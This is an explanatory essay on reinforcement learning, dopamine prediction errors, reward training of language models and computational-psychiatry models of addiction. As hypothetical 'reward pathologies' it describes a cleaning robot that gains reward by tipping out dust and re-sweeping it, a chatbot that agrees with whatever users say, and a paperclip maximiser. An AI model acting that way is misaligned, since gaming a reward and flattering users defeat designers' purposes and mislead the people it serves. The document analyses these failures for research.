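# Reward pathologies in artificial agents and the computational psychiatry of addiction, compulsion and anhedonia

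## Reward learning in animals, machines and language models

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent uses reward to learn what to do. The agent may be a rat in a maze, a person at a slot machine or a computer program, and much the same equations apply to all three. Engineers use these equations to build artificial agents, and neuroscientists use them to explain how animals learn. Psychiatric researchers have adopted them to describe addiction, compulsion and anhedonia (a loss of interest or pleasure) as specific faults in how a person values outcomes, learns from them or plans.

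If a disorder is a fault in an algorithm, an artificial agent that runs a similar algorithm might develop a similar fault. A reward pathology here means a lasting failure of behaviour caused by how reward is specified, how the agent learns from it or how the agent uses it to make choices. Clinical terms applied to machines describe patterns of computation and behaviour, without implying that AI systems do or do not suffer.

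### States, rewards and values

An office worker who passes a café each morning is an example of an agent. The state is the agent's current situation, such as standing at the street corner or at the café counter. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as entering the café or walking on. A policy is the rule, often a set of probabilities, that assigns actions to states.

Reward is a single number that arrives after a step. Designers build an artificial agent's learning algorithm to increase this number. In an animal, reward is the signal that researchers think has the same role, though a brain probably has no single such signal and the number is an abstraction from many signals.

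Value is the total future reward an agent expects from a state or action, with later reward counted for less. The street corner offers nothing to drink, but it has value because it leads to the counter. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight reward loses with each step of delay:

V(s) = the expected total of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A reward of 1 that comes two steps after the next reward counts for 0.81 if the discount factor γ is 0.9, but only 0.25 if γ is 0.5. At the lower value, the agent will often prefer a smaller reward that comes sooner.

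### Learning from prediction errors

An agent that wanted to check its value estimates against this sum would have to wait until all the rewards had come in. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology and biology in the early 1980s, removes the wait. Everything in the sum after the first reward is simply the value of the next state, discounted once. Correct values must therefore satisfy V(s) = r + γV(s′) on average, where s′ is the next state. A single step of experience shows how far the stored values are from that, and the gap is the reward prediction error:

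δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent then corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The fraction α is the learning rate. Near 1, the latest outcome nearly overwrites everything before it; near 0, the estimate hardly moves.

Suppose coffee is worth 1, the values of the corner and the counter both start at 0, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. On the first morning, the step from corner to counter produces no error because both values are still 0. The next three updates are as follows.

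| Step | Prediction error δ | New value |
|---|---|---|
| First morning, counter to coffee | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 | V(counter) = 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Second morning, corner to counter | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | V(corner) = 0 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 |
| Second morning, counter to coffee | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | V(counter) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 |

On the second morning, the corner gains value before any coffee arrives, only because it leads to the counter, which now has value. Over many mornings, V(counter) approaches 1, V(corner) approaches 0.9, and the errors shrink toward zero, so learning stops. If the café runs out of coffee, the error at the counter is 0 − 1 = −1, and V(counter) falls.

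Animal experiments support the claim that learning stops when the prediction error does. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) cites an effect called blocking. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then presents the light together with a sound, and food follows as before. The rat still treats the light as a sign of food but learns nothing about the sound, even though food has followed it every time. Because the light already fully predicts the food, there is no error from which the sound could acquire value.

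### From values to choices

The same rule can learn the value of an action, usually written Q. An agent with such values still needs a way of choosing, and the usual one in models of human behaviour is the softmax rule. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, give it in this form, where the sum runs over all the options:

probability of choosing option k = exp(βQₖ) / Σ exp(βQᵢ)

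The parameter β, the inverse temperature, sets how strictly choice follows value. If the café is worth 0.9 and a tea stall 0.6, the worker picks each with equal probability at β = 0, but picks the café 57% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% of the time at β = 10. A low β may reflect deliberate exploration or inattention, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

β is also hard to distinguish from reward sensitivity (ρ), the factor by which an agent scales a reward before learning from it. If values start at zero, halving ρ halves every learned value, so the softmax rule gives the same choice probabilities as if β had been halved. Someone who is less sensitive to reward can therefore look the same in the data as someone who chooses more erratically.

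Agents also differ in where their values come from. Suppose a colleague tells the worker one evening that the café has stopped selling coffee. Under model-free control, the worker chooses by stored values or response tendencies, without working out consequences. The news leaves the stored value of the corner at 0.9, so the worker turns in as usual the next morning. Finding no coffee lowers V(counter) to 0.5, but V(corner) begins to fall only on the second morning, when the worker approaches the counter again and it drops to 0.675. Model-based control predicts the consequences of actions and evaluates them. A worker who chooses this way knows that turning in leads to the counter and that the counter no longer has coffee, and so walks past on the first morning.

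Psychologists use the devaluation test to tell whether an agent is planning or relying on stored values. They make an outcome worthless and check, before any relearning, whether the agent still works for it. Neither kind of control is a defect in itself. Planning goes wrong when the agent's model of the world is wrong, and it takes more computation than using stored values, which are slow to revise. People seem to use both, and many models of human choice include a parameter for the balance between them.

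### Dopamine as a prediction error

Certain neurons in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine across wide areas of the brain, including those involved in motivation and goal-directed action. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) proposed that brief changes in the firing of these neurons carry the prediction error δ. In their theory, this signal both corrects the brain's predictions of reward and influences the choice of actions.

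The evidence came from Wolfram Schultz's laboratory, which recorded the activity of single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on to get a reward of juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the reward. After several days, they fired the burst when the light came on instead and no longer responded to the reward. When a trained monkey made a mistake and the expected juice did not come, firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due.

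Each of these results matches a value of δ. Unexpected juice gives a positive error, expected juice gives none and missing juice gives a negative one. The burst at the light occurs because the monkey cannot predict when the light will appear. The moment before it therefore has almost no value, and the light suddenly raises the expected reward. The error at that step is γV(light) − 0, which stays positive however long the training lasts.

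Schultz and colleagues also simulated the process, with a cue that preceded a fixed reward by 20 time steps. They modelled the neurons' firing as a resting rate plus δ, and the simulated signal moved from reward to cue much as the recorded one had. To match the timing, they had to assume that the brain represents a cue as a series of separate signals, one for each moment since it appeared. They conceded that almost nothing was known about how the brain does this, so the match in timing supports the theory less strongly than the shift of the burst does. Recordings of this kind also show only that the firing resembles δ, not that the brain learns from it.

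Evidence in humans is more limited. *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders* (Liebenow, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports signs that dopamine in the human brain tracks reward prediction errors, but no demonstration that these are specifically temporal-difference errors. The hypothesis has remained influential, although later work disputes parts of it, including how far reward learning depends on dopamine. It also gave models of addiction an obvious starting point, because cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effect on its target neurons.

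### Fitting the equations to people

Computational psychiatry uses models like these to look for the processes behind psychiatric symptoms. Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *A Reinforcement Learning and Decision-Making framework for understanding Mental Disorders*, divide a decision into representing the state, valuing the options, selecting an action and evaluating the outcome, and argue that a disturbance at any stage can spread to the others. To locate the disturbance, researchers have people make a long series of choices, for instance between slot machines that pay out with different probabilities. For each candidate pair of α and β, they run the model through the person's actual choices and outcomes and calculate the probability it assigns to each choice. The fitted values are the pair that makes the whole sequence most probable. Researchers compare these values between patients and other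 people, or relate them to scores on symptom questionnaires. The estimates can be inaccurate even when the model is right. When Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 players with known parameters and fitted the model to their choices, they recovered the true values fairly well for β between 1 and 10 and less well outside that range. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, gave 548 people five common tasks and retested 115 of them two weeks later. The parameters were stable over time, but those that should have measured similar things in different tasks were mostly unrelated. Only two of the tasks showed any relation to symptoms, and both relations were weak. It is therefore safest to read a fitted learning rate as a description of how someone behaved in one task, unless further evidence shows that it is a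 trait of the person.

### How reward trains a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that its weights determine. In the terms above, the model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

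Reinforcement learning for language models usually begins with a model that already writes fluently because it has learned to predict a large body of text. The model generates answers, a scorer rates them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scorer is a second network called a reward model, which developers train on people's judgements of which answers are better (described in detail in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For mathematics and programming, an automatic check can replace the reward model. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a program that returns 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, while *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) scores correct answers +1 and incorrect ones −1.

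The adjustment follows a policy gradient. In its simplest form,

θ ← θ + ηA∇log π(y|x)

where θ stands for the weights, η for the size of the step and ∇log π(y|x) for the direction of change that most quickly makes answer y more probable. The advantage A measures how much better the answer scored than expected. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable and a negative one makes it less so.

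Group relative policy optimization, a common method for training with automatic checks, samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If one answer in four is correct, with correct answers scoring 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer then gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and, as *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) points out, the model learns nothing from the prompt.

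This is close to the monkey's fully predicted juice. The group average serves as the expectation, as V(s) does in the equation for δ, and learning follows the difference between the score and that expectation. The two calculations differ in other ways. The group method stores no values and computes a new expectation for each prompt. Its advantages always sum to zero within a group, so the answers to a prompt can't all have positive advantages. Each answer also gets only one score, at the end, which applies equally to every token, so a faulty step in a correct answer is reinforced as much as a sound one.

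Many training runs also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, known as the reference model. The objective is then the expected reward minus λD, where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have departed from those of the reference model, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the model near the language it learned earlier, while the reward selects for success at the task. An answer that the reference model would almost never have produced needs enough extra reward to outweigh the penalty. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models that the conventions differ when the reward comes from an automatic check.

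Policy-gradient training is model-free because it strengthens high-scoring responses without predicting their consequences. A model trained this way can still write out a plan and compare possible outcomes before it answers. The training method therefore does not determine whether the model's behaviour in use is model-free or model-based.

The larger difference from animals is when learning happens. A monkey keeps learning from reward throughout its life, in the same situations in which it acts. A language model's score changes its weights during training, but in ordinary use there is usually no score and the weights stay fixed. A user's thanks or complaint reaches the model only as more text. That text changes the state and so can alter the next reply, but it produces no prediction error and does not change the weights unless developers collect the conversation for later training. When a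 deployed model persists in behaviour that once earned reward, the cause must be either what training left in the weights or the text the model has been given, since no reward is sustaining the behaviour.

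## What counts as a reward pathology

A reward pathology is a lasting failure in an agent's behaviour that can be traced to reward. A deployed model that keeps doing what once earned it reward does not necessarily have a pathology, since nearly everything a trained agent does well fits that description.

The first condition excludes the mistakes of ordinary learning. The worker who still goes to the café after it has stopped selling coffee is wrong for a few mornings. At a learning rate of 0.5, ten visits without coffee reduce the value of the counter from 1 to about 0.001, so ordinary learning would not explain a worker who still went after two months. For a deployed language model, whose weights are fixed, "lasting" must mean that the behaviour recurs across many conversations or survives further training.

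Requiring a link to reward excludes a robot with a jammed wheel, as well as much of psychiatry. *Advances in the computational understanding of mental illness* (Huys, Browning and colleagues, 2020) divides the field's theories into those based on dynamical systems, Bayesian inference and reinforcement learning. If a hallucination is a faulty inference about what is present, it belongs in the Bayesian group and is not a reward pathology. The remaining condition, failure, is the difficult one because someone has to define what success would have been.

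### Symptom, mechanism and cause

A symptom is behaviour an observer can see, such as smoking forty cigarettes a day. The mechanism is the step in learning or choosing that produces the behaviour. The cause is whatever made the mechanism work that way, such as a drug, an upbringing or a line of code.

One symptom can have several causes. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, describes at least four mechanisms that can keep a person using a drug. The drug may inflate the dopamine signal, so the person overvalues the drug. It may speed up the shift to habit, so the person keeps taking it despite knowing better. The person may plan competently from a false belief, like a teenager who thinks smoking will make him attractive. Or the person may give the future too little weight. Redish concludes that addiction is "a symptom, not a disease", and that treatment has to depend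 on which mechanism is active.

Even the symptom can depend on how researchers measure it. In one kind of experiment, a rat must press a lever once for its first dose of cocaine, and the number of presses required doubles with each dose until the rat gives up. Rats will press more times for cocaine than for saccharin. Yet when Serge Ahmed's laboratory gave the same rats a choice between two levers, one for each substance, they reliably chose saccharin. Redish suggests that the rising number of presses probably engages the habit system and the choice engages planning, and that the two systems value cocaine differently. Whether or not that is right, neither test alone is enough to establish how much a rat values cocaine.

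### Harmful dysfunction

Persistence despite high prices or serious harm is an unreliable test for a reward pathology. Researchers often measure addiction by how little a person's consumption falls as the price rises, but as Redish points out, demand for oxygen is just as insensitive to price, and people admire some kinds of persistence despite harm. The gymnast Kerri Strug vaulted on a sprained ankle at the 1996 Olympics, and the poet Osip Mandelstam went on writing after Stalin sent him to the gulag.

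Jerome Wakefield, a theorist of psychiatry, proposed in 1992 that a mental disorder is a harmful dysfunction. A mechanism is dysfunctional when it fails to do what it is for, which in a living thing means what natural selection shaped it to do. Harm is society's judgement about what it wants to change. Redish gives examples of each without the other. Tribal war is extremely harmful but probably reflects human behaviour as it evolved. Synaesthesia, in which a sound may evoke a colour, is a harmless dysfunction. On Wakefield's account, neither is a disorder. Judgements of harm can also change independently of dysfunction, as in the United States, where opinion on marijuana has softened although the drug's effects on the brain have not changed.

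Redish's example of a dysfunction is heroin, which acts on receptors that signal pleasure and that did not evolve to respond to it. But these receptors respond to heroin much as they respond to the body's own opioids, and the difference is in the supply of molecules around them. One could call that a dysfunction, or normal functioning in an environment for which the receptors are badly suited. The same ambiguity often arises in AI systems.

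### What an artefact is for

AI systems have no evolved function, so a pathology in them has to be defined against another standard. This could be the designers' intended purpose, the training objective, or the goal the agent learned. These are usually similar enough that there is no need to distinguish them, but all three can differ from one another.

Suppose a company builds a robot to keep floors clean and gives it a reward of 1 for every gram of dust it lifts. In the training rooms the dust always lay on rugs, and the robot learned to find a rug and sweep it. It now stands in a room with 10 grams of dust on bare tiles and one clean rug. It could spend the day in any of these ways:

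| Behaviour | Floor | Reward | Standard it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeps the tiles once and stops | Clean | 10 | Designers' purpose |
| Sweeps the tiles, tips the dust out and starts again, for five rounds | Dirty for much of the day | 50 | Training objective |
| Sweeps the rug all day | Dirty | 0 | Learned goal |

The learned goal is the weakest of these standards. Observers have to infer it from behaviour, and a model-free robot may have no real goal, only a tendency to move toward rugs. An agent would also rarely malfunction by this standard, because anything it did persistently would be evidence of its goal. The training objective is precise, but by that standard the dust-tipping robot would count as healthy. That leaves the designers' purpose, which is vague and sometimes disputed but matches what people mean when they say the robot has failed. The other two standards still help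 to find where the failure began.

### Three places a fault can start

*Decision-Theoretic Psychiatry* (Huys, Guitart-Masip and colleagues, 2015) traces failures of decision-making to the framing of the task, the cognitive mechanisms that solve it, or the historical data available from the environment. *Computational Psychiatry for Computers* (Schulz and Dayan, 2020) restates these as the wrong problem, the wrong solution and the wrong environment, and applies them to machines. In an agent trained by reinforcement learning, they correspond to a misspecified reward, faulty learning or choice, and unrepresentative training data.

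A chatbot that agrees with whatever its user says could have a fault in its task, its training method or its experience. The task is at fault if the reward model scores agreeing with users above correcting them. The method is at fault if the scores are sound but the training algorithm settled on agreement before the model learned to check claims. The experience is at fault if the users in the training conversations were nearly always right, so that agreeing with them was nearly always correct. A single conversation is not enough to tell which fault is responsible.

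Schulz and Dayan give anxiety as an example of the wrong problem in people. Someone whose overriding aim is to avoid catastrophe will seem unreasonably cautious to others, even if every step of their reasoning is sound. The example for machines is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that maximises the number of paperclips and eventually turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories.

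An agent that is solving the right problem can still reach the wrong solution. Some error is unavoidable, because no agent can calculate long-run value exactly in a realistic environment. Brains and programs therefore take shortcuts, which lead to predictable errors. For example, people who stop a calculation early to save effort get systematically biased answers. Relying too much on either model-free or model-based control is another fault of this kind, and Schulz and Dayan cite research that links it to several psychiatric conditions.

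An agent is in the wrong environment when its environment differs from the one it adapted to. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger built an apparatus in which a cup of food moved away from a chick at twice the chick's speed when the chick approached, and toward the chick when it retreated. Chicks approach food by default, which works almost everywhere else but could not work here. Schulz and Dayan pair this with a possibly apocryphal story about machine learning, in which researchers in the 1960s trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks in photographs of forest. The researchers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather.

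Faults of this last kind can keep themselves going. Schulz and Dayan describe a child who learns in an unreliable environment to take a small treat at once, and who then moves to a reliable one. A child who never waits never finds out that waiting now brings a larger reward. Suppose the child chooses by the softmax rule, and taking the treat has a learned value of 1 and waiting a learned value of 0, although waiting would now bring 2. With an inverse temperature β of 10, the child waits about once in 22,000 choices. With a β of 1, the child waits 27% of the time and soon learns better. Both children learned the fault from the same history, but it persists only in the one with the high β, so what sustains a fault can differ from what started it.

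The standards from the cleaning robot example help to locate a fault. If an agent that perfectly maximised the written reward would not do what the designers wanted, the task is at fault. If it would, but the actual agent does badly even in situations like those in its training, the method is at fault. If the actual agent does well in those situations and fails only elsewhere, its experience is at fault. The cleaning robot has two faults. It learned to sweep rugs in its training rooms, and it would be rewarded for tipping out dust, though it has not yet discovered this. Training it on bare tiles would correct the first fault and might well expose the second.

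### Ten vulnerabilities in the decision process

Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008) proposed a more detailed list of ten vulnerabilities to addiction and defended it against critics in *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*. Their theory describes a planning system, a habit system and a process that recognises which situation the agent is in. The vulnerabilities are points at which these can fail. The right-hand column adds the class in which each failure mainly starts.

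| Vulnerability | What goes wrong | Main place |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Departure from homeostasis | The body is out of balance, as in withdrawal, and the drug restores it | Task |
| 2. Changed set points | Long use shifts the internal level that the body defends as normal | Task |
| 3. Reward-like signals | The drug directly produces signals that normally accompany something good | Task |
| 4. Overvaluation in planning | The person expects too much from the outcome | Method |
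| 5. Faulty search | Planning covers too few actions and outcomes, or the wrong ones | Method |
| 6. Misclassified situations | The person treats different situations as alike, or like ones as different | Method |
| 7. Overvaluation in habits | The stored value of taking the drug is too high | Method |
| 8. Imbalance between systems | Habit controls behaviour where planning should, or the reverse | Method |
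| 9. Over-fast discounting | Later consequences count for too little | Task |
| 10. Changed learning rates | The person learns too much or too little from each error | Method |

Some of these placements are debatable. Discounting falls under the task because the discount factor γ is part of the definition of value, so changing it changes the problem the agent is solving. But if a smoker wants to live to ninety and still discounts steeply, the method has arguably failed. A child in an unreliable home has good reason to discount, and if this later becomes a fault, the source is the child's experience. Overvaluation in planning can also begin with misleading information.

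Some items on the list also apply to machines better than others. Items 7, 9 and 10 correspond to the stored values, the discount factor γ and the learning rate α in the equations of temporal-difference learning, so any program that uses those equations could have these faults. Items 1 and 2 require an internal state that the agent must keep in balance, and most artificial agents have none.

None of the ten vulnerabilities lies mainly in the agent's experience, and some of the objections concerned this gap. Neal and Wood (2008) complained that the scheme attributed faults in planning and habit almost entirely to drugs' effects on the brain, even though ordinary psychological factors can disrupt the same systems. Several other commentators argued that addiction arises from social conditions. Redish and colleagues answered that social conditions can change the variables that enter a decision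 and so create additional vulnerabilities. They also accepted that Pavlovian learning, in which a cue triggers an action such as approaching food, adds further ways to fail. They thus kept the framework but admitted that the list of ten was incomplete.

Another commentary, *Different vulnerabilities for addiction may contribute to the same phenomena* (2008), suggested that the list could perhaps be reduced to fewer, more basic items. Impulsivity, for instance, covers several of them besides fast discounting, and several may also contribute to the hold that drug cues have on attention. Real decisions about drugs involve outcomes that are uncertain as well as delayed. The vulnerabilities also interact, which is a more serious problem for diagnosis because a patient with two faults may not resemble a patient with either one alone. Redish and colleagues conceded that further work was needed to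 show whether their taxonomy helps to identify and treat different groups of patients.

### A perfect maximiser of a bad reward

Suppose the cleaning robot gets more training and settles on tipping out dust and sweeping it up again. Its values are now accurate and its prediction errors average zero. If it plans, it will also pass a devaluation test by stopping when told that dust no longer earns reward. The fault therefore lies entirely in the task, not in how the robot learns or chooses, and more training of the same kind will only entrench the behaviour. This is still a reward pathology, because the behaviour is lasting, defeats the designers' purpose and traces back to the reward they wrote.

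Calling such a capable learner pathological may seem odd, and psychiatry has long had a similar dispute about whether a patient has a damaged brain or a sound one that has learned the wrong lessons or pursues the wrong ends. The dispute is hard to settle in people because any behaviour is optimal under some reward function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. A heavy drinker may be choosing badly by his own standards or may value drinking that much, and we cannot tell which from his choices alone.

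The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz went further and argued that psychiatry gives medical names to deviant behaviour without an adequate biological basis, at the expense of people's autonomy. We can see the difficulty without fully accepting his argument. Two lumps of sugar are better than one for a hungry rat, and an experimenter can measure how far the rat falls short of getting them. It is much less clear what a hungry person who is trying to lose weight ought to want.

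A mismatch between reward and purpose is easier to identify in artificial agents. Their reward exists as code, or as a network that engineers can query, and the designers can say what they meant it to achieve, so there is evidence that does not depend on the agent's behaviour. This advantage disappears when people disagree about the purpose. A recommendation system that keeps its users watching until three in the morning may be doing exactly what the company built it to do. If so, by the designers' standard it is harmful but not dysfunctional, like tribal war on Wakefield's account, and does not count as a reward pathology.

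### How psychiatry became a proposal for AI safety

Researchers proposed describing AI failures as mental disorders before anyone had tested the idea experimentally. In 2014 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy discussed how an agent might behave addictively by collecting high rewards in ways that defeat its long-term objectives. In 2017 Hutan Ashrafian asked whether artificial intelligences could suffer from mental illness, and argued that a robot able to act just like a human would also be prone to human abnormalities.

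Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018), in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, judged such arguments too general and set out a research programme. They thought AI systems were becoming too complex for engineers to establish formally which states a system could reach. People study human misbehaviour at many levels, from neurons to societies, and the researchers proposed psychopathology as a workable level for studying it in machines.

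The programme had three parts. Researchers would first build mathematical models of disorders and test them in simulation. They would then develop ways to diagnose agents by detecting unusual behaviour and classifying it against a catalogue modelled on the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook. Finally, they would treat agents by retraining them in controlled settings, as in behavioural therapy, or by manipulating the reward signal from outside, as in medication. Behzadan and colleagues warned that deleting harmful experiences from an agent's memory might make its behaviour worse. They soon tried the programme's approach on agents playing the video game Snake.

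They held that AI behaviour harmful to the agent, its environment or society counts as a psychological disorder. That definition is so broad that the label does little to distinguish one failure from another. They also relied on statistical deviation, which is awkward for machines because a fault common to every copy of a model used by millions of people would be the norm.

Schulz and Dayan came to the subject from neuroscience. Dayan had helped to develop the prediction-error theory of dopamine and had co-written *Decision-Theoretic Psychiatry*. Their argument relies on a problem that people and machines share, more than on resemblance between symptoms. Any system that has to choose in an uncertain and changing world must use approximations, and no approximation works everywhere. They considered only decisions, not emotions. The neuroscientist Zachary Mainen had made a related argument in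 a 2018 newspaper article about depressed robots.

They then imagined a diagnostic manual for computers, called "DSM5c". Machines don't have fatigue, boredom or the severe limits of human memory, but they have other weaknesses. Some control programs act less as their uncertainty rises. When uncertainty is very high, they may stop acting altogether, and then they can't collect the information that would reduce it, much like the child who never waits. Trading programs can shut down like this when they detect a sharp rise in buying and selling, and the shutdown makes the market's swings worse.

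Schulz and Dayan called it "a fool's errand" to treat an agent by directly rewriting its network's millions of weights. Engineers can instead change the reward, the algorithm's settings or the agent's experience. They can often correct a mistaken expectation about the environment by supplying new experience. This matters most for agents that choose their own experience, since they may never encounter the evidence against their expectations. Engineers can also reset some parameters directly, such as the balance between model-based and model-free control. The reward is harder to repair because a replacement may also have unintended consequences.

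## Addiction as an error signal that never reaches zero

A person stops learning about a coffee counter once its stored value matches what the coffee is worth. Redish proposed in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004) that learning about cocaine never stops. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the user expected the dose. If the brain treats a brief rise in dopamine as a positive prediction error, every dose counts as better than expected. Such an error is noncompensable, meaning it remains however well the agent has learned to expect the outcome.

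### The drug's term in the learning rule

Redish began with the usual prediction error, written for an agent that leaves state Sₖ and, after a delay d, enters state Sₗ and receives a reward R(Sₗ):

δ = γᵈ[R(Sₗ) + V(Sₗ)] − V(Sₖ)

Here the delay discounts the reward as well as the value of the next state. For a drug, Redish added a term D(Sₗ), the dopamine surge that the drug causes directly, and took the larger of two quantities:

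δ = max{γᵈ[R(Sₗ) + V(Sₗ)] − V(Sₖ) + D(Sₗ), D(Sₗ)}

The agent then updates V(Sₖ) by αδ as usual. The first quantity in the braces is the ordinary error plus a bonus of D. The second is D alone, which acts as a floor. On any step that delivers the drug, the error can't fall below D, however high V(Sₖ) has already risen. (Read literally, the formula would also rule out negative errors for ordinary rewards, where D is 0. Redish intended the ordinary rule to apply there.)

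Suppose a dose has R = 1 and D = 0.025, the values Redish used in his simulations, and the learning rate is 0.1, with negligible discounting and nothing of value afterwards. The first dose produces an error of 1.025 and raises V from 0 to 0.1025. The errors then shrink as V rises, until the 36th dose takes V just past 1. From there 1.025 − V is less than 0.025, so the error stays at its floor of 0.025, and every further dose adds 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025 to V without limit.

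If we remove the floor and keep the bonus, the error is 1.025 − V, which reaches zero when V is 1.025. Learning then stops, as it does for coffee.

| Doses or rewards so far | Ordinary reward of 1 | Drug with bonus only | Drug with bonus and floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.668 |
| 36 | 0.977 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 1.162 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 3.412 |

With the bonus alone, the drug is therefore equivalent to a slightly larger cup of coffee. An agent that learns a value of 1.025 has learned correctly from the signal it receives, so if its behaviour is a failure, the fault is in the task. With the floor, the learning method itself is at fault, because the stored value after 1,000 doses is more than three times what any dose has delivered.

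In Redish's model, the reward R explains why people enjoy a drug and take it early on, and the surge D explains the gradual change to compulsive use. The model produces this change without assuming that the brain becomes more sensitive to dopamine or more tolerant of it.

Redish thought it highly unlikely, however, that values in a real brain grow without limit, because the body adapts to cocaine. In a further simulation, he multiplied every reward and every drug surge by 0.99 for each dose taken so far. In the example above, the floor could then add no more than 0.25 in total. Ordinary rewards shrink by the same factor and have no floor, so the drug's value still rises relative to theirs. He found that these agents behaved much like the original ones, although all their values stayed finite.

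### Preference and price

In Redish's main simulation, an agent chose repeatedly between paths to a drug and to an ordinary reward. Its preference for the drug was stronger between the 750th and 1,000th actions than between the 250th and 500th. It still shifted away from the drug when the ordinary reward was larger.

The values in the table show how this happens if the agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to its value, which is roughly the rule Redish used. Against an ordinary reward of 1, it picks the drug 54% of the time after 100 doses and 77% after 1,000. Against a reward of 3, the figures are 28% and 53%, so after 1,000 doses the agent takes the drug more often than not, even though the alternative delivers three times as much reward.

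Redish also attached a cost to each choice and counted the choices the agent made in a fixed period, as a fraction of the number it made at no cost. This fraction fell with a slope of −1.5 for natural rewards and −0.8 for the drug, so a cost of 0.1 removed about 15% of choices for natural rewards and 8% for the drug. Economists call demand that responds weakly to price inelastic. In the model, demand for the drug becomes more inelastic with use, because the cost stays the same while the drug's value grows. Redish suggested that vouchers, which some clinics give patients for staying off drugs, should therefore work best early in the move from casual use to addiction.

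It is difficult to check this in animals because cocaine also makes them more active. Rats press more for cocaine than for saccharin, but choose saccharin when offered both. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* proposes the increased activity as the reason, which is a simpler explanation than Redish's separate habit and planning systems. When the experimenters imposed a ten-minute wait after each reward to let the stimulant effect wear off, rats gave up on cocaine at about the same number of presses per reward as on saccharin. The wait didn't change how hard they worked for saccharin. At least some of the extra pressing for cocaine in the usual test therefore seems to reflect the drug's effect on activity rather than how much the rats value it.

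### Tests of the noncompensable signal

In an animal trained to expect juice after a cue, the cue triggers a dopamine burst and the juice does not. Redish predicted that with a drug there would be two bursts, one at the cue because it raises expected value and another at the drug because it releases dopamine directly. Phillips and colleagues had already found both bursts in rats trained with cocaine. Aragona and colleagues confirmed them in 2009, but in different places. The cue raised dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, and the drug raised it in the surrounding shell. According to *Disordered gambling*, tests in humans have given less clear results.

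The double surge is weak evidence for the model because neither surge shows that the drug's value keeps rising. The theory assumed cocaine's direct effect on dopamine, and ordinary learning can explain the response to the cue.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues in 2010 comes closer to testing the floor. They trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. If halving the dose halves both R and D in the worked example, the remaining lever's value should still rise by 0.00125 per dose with the floor, but fall toward 0.5125 without it. The results did not fit Redish's model, as he later acknowledged. A smaller dose than expected appears to produce a negative error, just as a smaller cup of coffee would.

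Blocking provides another test. If an animal has already learned that a light predicts food, it fails to learn about a sound added to the light. With a drug in place of food, the error would never fall below D, so the sound should gain value too. Redish therefore predicted that blocking would not occur with addictive drugs, but Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler found in 2007 that it did occur with cocaine.

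How much the drug signal weakens blocking depends on the size of D. With the numbers in the worked example, a sound added to a fully trained light would gain 0.0025 per pairing, or 0.15 after 60 pairings, while a sound trained alone would reach 1.06. A small drug signal would therefore weaken blocking without abolishing it, and an experiment might not detect the weakening. The cocaine result is better evidence against a large noncompensable signal than against a small one.

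In *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) repeated the test with food and nicotine in 134 male rats. For ten days, each rat received its reward either with a first cue or separately from it. For four more days, every rat received the reward with a second cue, and rats in the blocking groups had the first cue at the same time. The rats could then press a lever that turned on the second cue. A rat that had learned to value this cue should press that lever more than an inactive one.

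The food groups showed blocking. They made 59% of their presses on the second cue's lever if the first cue had already predicted food, and 69% if it had not. The corresponding figures for the nicotine groups were 57% and 55%. Neither was reliably above the 50% expected by chance, so there was no clear learning about the second cue for the first to block, and the result doesn't show that blocking was absent.

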